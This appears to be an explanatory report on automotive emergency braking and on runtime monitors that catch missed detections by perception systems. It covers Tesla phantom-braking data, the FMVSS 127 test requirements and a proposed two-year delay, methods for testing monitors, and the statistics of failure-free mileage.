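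With 47 false alarms an hour and one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours, the chance that any given alarm is correct is about 1 in 47,000, or 0.002%, which is too low to justify even gentle slowing. Given the assumed harms of a miss and of an unnecessary response, false alarms would have to fall below about 0.8 an hour to justify slowing gently, and to about one per 100 hours to justify braking hard.

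The rule also requires a probability, and a monitor's score is often not one. A developer has to check, for example, that about one in ten cases scored 0.1 contained an obstacle. There may be too few dangerous misses to do this check for them.

Ford's different thresholds for warning and braking follow the same logic. The NTSB suggests that greater concern about false braking may be why the system in Philadelphia did not act on a detection from radar alone. The rule supports having two thresholds, but it can't be used to check whether Ford set them correctly, because Ford has not published the error rates it used or how serious it considered each kind of error.

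### Phantom braking in Teslas

When a car slows sharply for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla.

By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), owners had sent the regulator 1,182 complaints, and reports to Tesla brought the total to about 25,900. None involved a crash or an injury. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared, which is harder than the comfortable braking in the earlier examples but about half as hard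 as emergency braking.

Many complaints described sunny weather with shadows on the road. If shadows caused the errors, they would cluster in consecutive frames, and waiting for several frames would not filter them out.

Some of Tesla's data also matched the timing of its switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. This is weak evidence against the argument that removing radar reduces false braking, because Tesla's software changed in other ways too, and NHTSA notes that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

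Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The cars probably improved, but some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it. The closing document does not report whether the updates made the cars miss more real obstacles, which would be the obvious drawback of a higher threshold.

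NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. This supports a low value of F for moderate braking. It is much weaker evidence about false emergency braking, because the investigation covered only slowing by cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not AEB.

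### What the US braking standard tests

Nearly all new cars in the United States have AEB. IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge did not ensure that the systems worked at highway speed. According to NTSB, when Ford built the cars in the two fatal crashes, the US government's rating programme and IIHS tested AEB against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph. IIHS raised its test speed to 43 mph in 2025.

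Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, is much stricter. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the full text. In every test below, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead.

| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the tested car | Does the test driver also brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10 to 80 km/h (6 to 50 mph) | No |
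| Stopped | 70 to 100 km/h (43 to 62 mph) | Yes |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | No |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h | Yes |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Tested both ways |

The standard requires AEB to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, as NTSB says, but in tests above 50 mph the test driver presses the brake one second after the warning. The car does not have to stop by itself at those speeds, so the standard gives less protection to a driver who is looking at a phone.

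Between 62 and 90 mph, the range in which both Fords were travelling, the standard requires the system to brake when a collision is imminent but sets no minimum reduction in speed. A car could therefore comply and still hit a stopped vehicle at nearly full speed.

NTSB says the performance requirements also apply at night. The general duty to brake covers darkness, but the procedure for tests with a vehicle ahead specifies daylight. A car could therefore pass all of those tests without ever detecting a stopped vehicle at night.

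The test conditions also leave out much of what makes detection difficult. The road is dry and the sensors are clean, with no fog or rain. The car doesn't drive towards a low sun or under a bridge or overhead sign. Apart from the test objects, nothing stands within 7.4 metres of its path. These conditions make results repeatable, but they exclude the glare that hides real cars, as well as the overpasses and signs that Ford gave as its reason for not braking.

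In false-alarm tests, the standard requires the system to add less than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to whatever the driver applies. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment supplier 4activeSystems, lists two scenarios. In one, the car drives over a 25-millimetre-thick steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two vehicles standing outside its path. The steel plate is a sensible choice because it can return a strong radar echo but is harmless to drive over. However, two scenarios cannot show how often a car will brake unnecessarily on real roads, and neither involves shadows.

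The standard does address some silent failures. The system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including loss of performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and turn on a warning light for the driver when it finds one. It must also turn on the light if it adjusts its own performance below the required level. The standard mentions obstruction but not glare or fog, so a manufacturer might argue that a clean camera facing the sun has not malfunctioned.

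Manufacturers may no longer give ordinary drivers a switch to turn AEB off, except in a few cases such as towing. This would largely meet NTSB's request to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running, but only for vehicles built after the deadline.

### A deadline that may move to 2031

As of early December 2026, most manufacturers still have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. The delay is not yet final, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests it is. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

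NHTSA says the technology has not progressed as much as expected. In its preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, and the comments it receives could provide better public evidence on phantom braking than complaint counts do.

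The car industry has opposed parts of the standard from the start. Its main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. That November, NHTSA clarified the rules for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The alliance then predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (quoted in Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

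In January 2025 the alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

Safety groups object to the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls it unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars that rely on automatic braking. When NHTSA adopted the standard, it estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. A delay is easier to defend if the extra time goes into reducing false braking and improving detection at night, but the proposal does not require manufacturers to do either before 2031.

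### Ways to test a monitor

A braking test needs only a dummy car and a track. Testing a monitor is harder, because the detector has to fail first. Developers have three main ways to obtain failures.

Testers can inject faults, for example by deleting a car from the object list and checking whether the monitor detects the omission. This produces thousands of cases with known answers. Chen and colleagues did this with recordings, and Bansal and colleagues with a simulated vehicle. But deleting a car leaves everything else intact, including its lidar points and its earlier track, while a real miss may come with fog or an odd shape that also affects the monitor, so a high score on injected faults mainly shows that the monitor's logic works.

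Recorded drives contain the detector's real misses, but somebody has to find them, and the labels may omit the same objects that the detector missed. The recorded car also cannot react to the monitor's alarms, so the recording cannot show whether braking would have prevented a crash or caused a rear-end collision.

Simulation lets the car react, but its sensor data are artificial. Also, if a false alarm slows the car early in a run, the car may never reach the hazard being tested. To avoid this, Terrosi and colleagues drove each route without the monitor and recorded every action. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They counted any earlier alarm as false.

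This test cleanly compares the same drive with and without the monitor. It penalizes early warnings too heavily, because an alarm three seconds before a crash counts as an error even if it was about the right obstacle. It also favors the monitor, because in the test the monitor can prevent crashes but its false braking can never cause one.

Whatever the method, the count should include only misses that would affect safety, as in the work of Salvi and colleagues. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 objects in a test and only 20 are in the car's path. A monitor that catches 950 of the 1,000 misses could still overlook all 20. A stricter version would count only misses that last until braking can no longer help.

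### When a better driver makes a worse monitor

A monitor's test result applies only to the driving system it was tested with. Terrosi and colleagues showed this in a simulated city, where a neural network drove the car and a separate monitor, which used no machine learning, braked for obstacles detected by lidar. They saved the network at five stages of training, paired each version with the same monitor, and ran it through 2,400 scenarios with four levels of traffic.

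The monitor was judged by its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented out of those the network would have caused alone. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had the most training.

| | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal traffic, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
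| Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, training cut the network's own crash rate by 42% but did not make the vehicle with the monitor any safer. With twice as many vehicles, training cut the network's own crash rate by 26% but raised the crash rate of the vehicle with the monitor by 18%. With the monitor, version 5 did worse than version 2 at all four traffic levels.

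Coverage can fall as the network is trained. Suppose an early network causes 100 hazards, and the monitor can handle 80 of them. With training, the network learns to avoid 60 of those 80. That leaves 40 hazards, of which the monitor can handle 20, so its coverage drops from 80% to 50%, but the number of crashes stays at 20. For crashes to increase, the network must also create more of the hazards that the monitor can't handle, which evidently happened in the heavier traffic.

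A developer who measured coverage with version 2 and assumed it still held for version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels. The simulation gave 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

These effect sizes are not reliable estimates for real cars. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even at its best, and the study followed only one course of training. It reports no margins of error, and the 4% difference in normal traffic could be chance. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as a measure of how common it is. Even the first version of the network crashed less often with the monitor than without it.

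Developers retrain detectors on objects the detectors have missed, and common kinds of car supply most of the examples. The remaining misses are therefore likely to increasingly involve unusual vehicles, which a monitor trained on similar data may also overlook. Each update to the detector calls for a new test of the detector and monitor together, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### How many miles without a failure

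Suppose a developer claims that its cars will have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million miles. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). At one failure per 100 million miles, this chance falls to 5% after about 300 million miles. In general, supporting a claimed rate with 95% confidence takes about three times the claimed distance between failures, all of it failure-free. If one failure occurs, the required distance in this example rises to about 474 million miles.

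A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need almost 14 years to drive 300 million miles. The developer would change the software many times in that time, and strictly speaking the miles count only for the version that drove them. Terrosi and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove by road testing alone that a car meets such extreme requirements.

By the same rule, a short test can establish little. If a car drives over the steel plate 20 times without braking, the result supports only the claim that it brakes falsely in fewer than about 14% of passes. Tesla's 25,900 reports of phantom braking without a crash are a much larger sample, but not a fair one, because they are complaints and a driver who crashed may not have known that the car had braked by itself. If they were a fair sample, they would suggest that fewer than about one event in 8,600 leads to a crash.

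Splitting the safety claim into one about the detector and one about the monitor appears to eliminate most of the driving needed to support it. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous miss once in 10,000 miles, and the monitor fails to catch one in 10,000 of those misses. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught miss per 100 million miles. The developer can support the detector's rate with about 30,000 miles of driving.

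The monitor's figure is hard to support because the monitor would have to catch 30,000 dangerous misses in a row. Real misses occur once per 10,000 miles, so collecting that many would take 300 million miles, and the developer would save no test driving. Injected faults could supply 30,000 cases in a few days, but they support the figure only if the monitor handles them as it would handle real misses.

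Suppose instead that 1% of the real misses involve something neither the detector nor the monitor can recognise, such as an overturned trailer. The true rate of uncaught misses is then at least one per million miles, a hundred times the claimed rate. The injected faults would not reveal this if the developer made them by deleting ordinary cars. A sample of 300 real misses would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and collecting it would take about 3 million miles of driving. A large fleet can manage that, but ruling out a shared weakness that affects only one miss in 10,000 would take a hundred times as much driving.

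Joint failures are also hard to find in the data. When the detector misses a car and the monitor raises no alarm, the log looks the same as on an empty road, so engineers who review only the alarms will never find the case. They can instead work backwards through recordings from later detections. If the detector first recognised a stopped car at 10 metres, software can trace the car's position back through earlier frames and measure how long both the detector and the monitor missed it. This method still omits any object that the vehicle passed without ever detecting, unless another sensor or a person noticed it.
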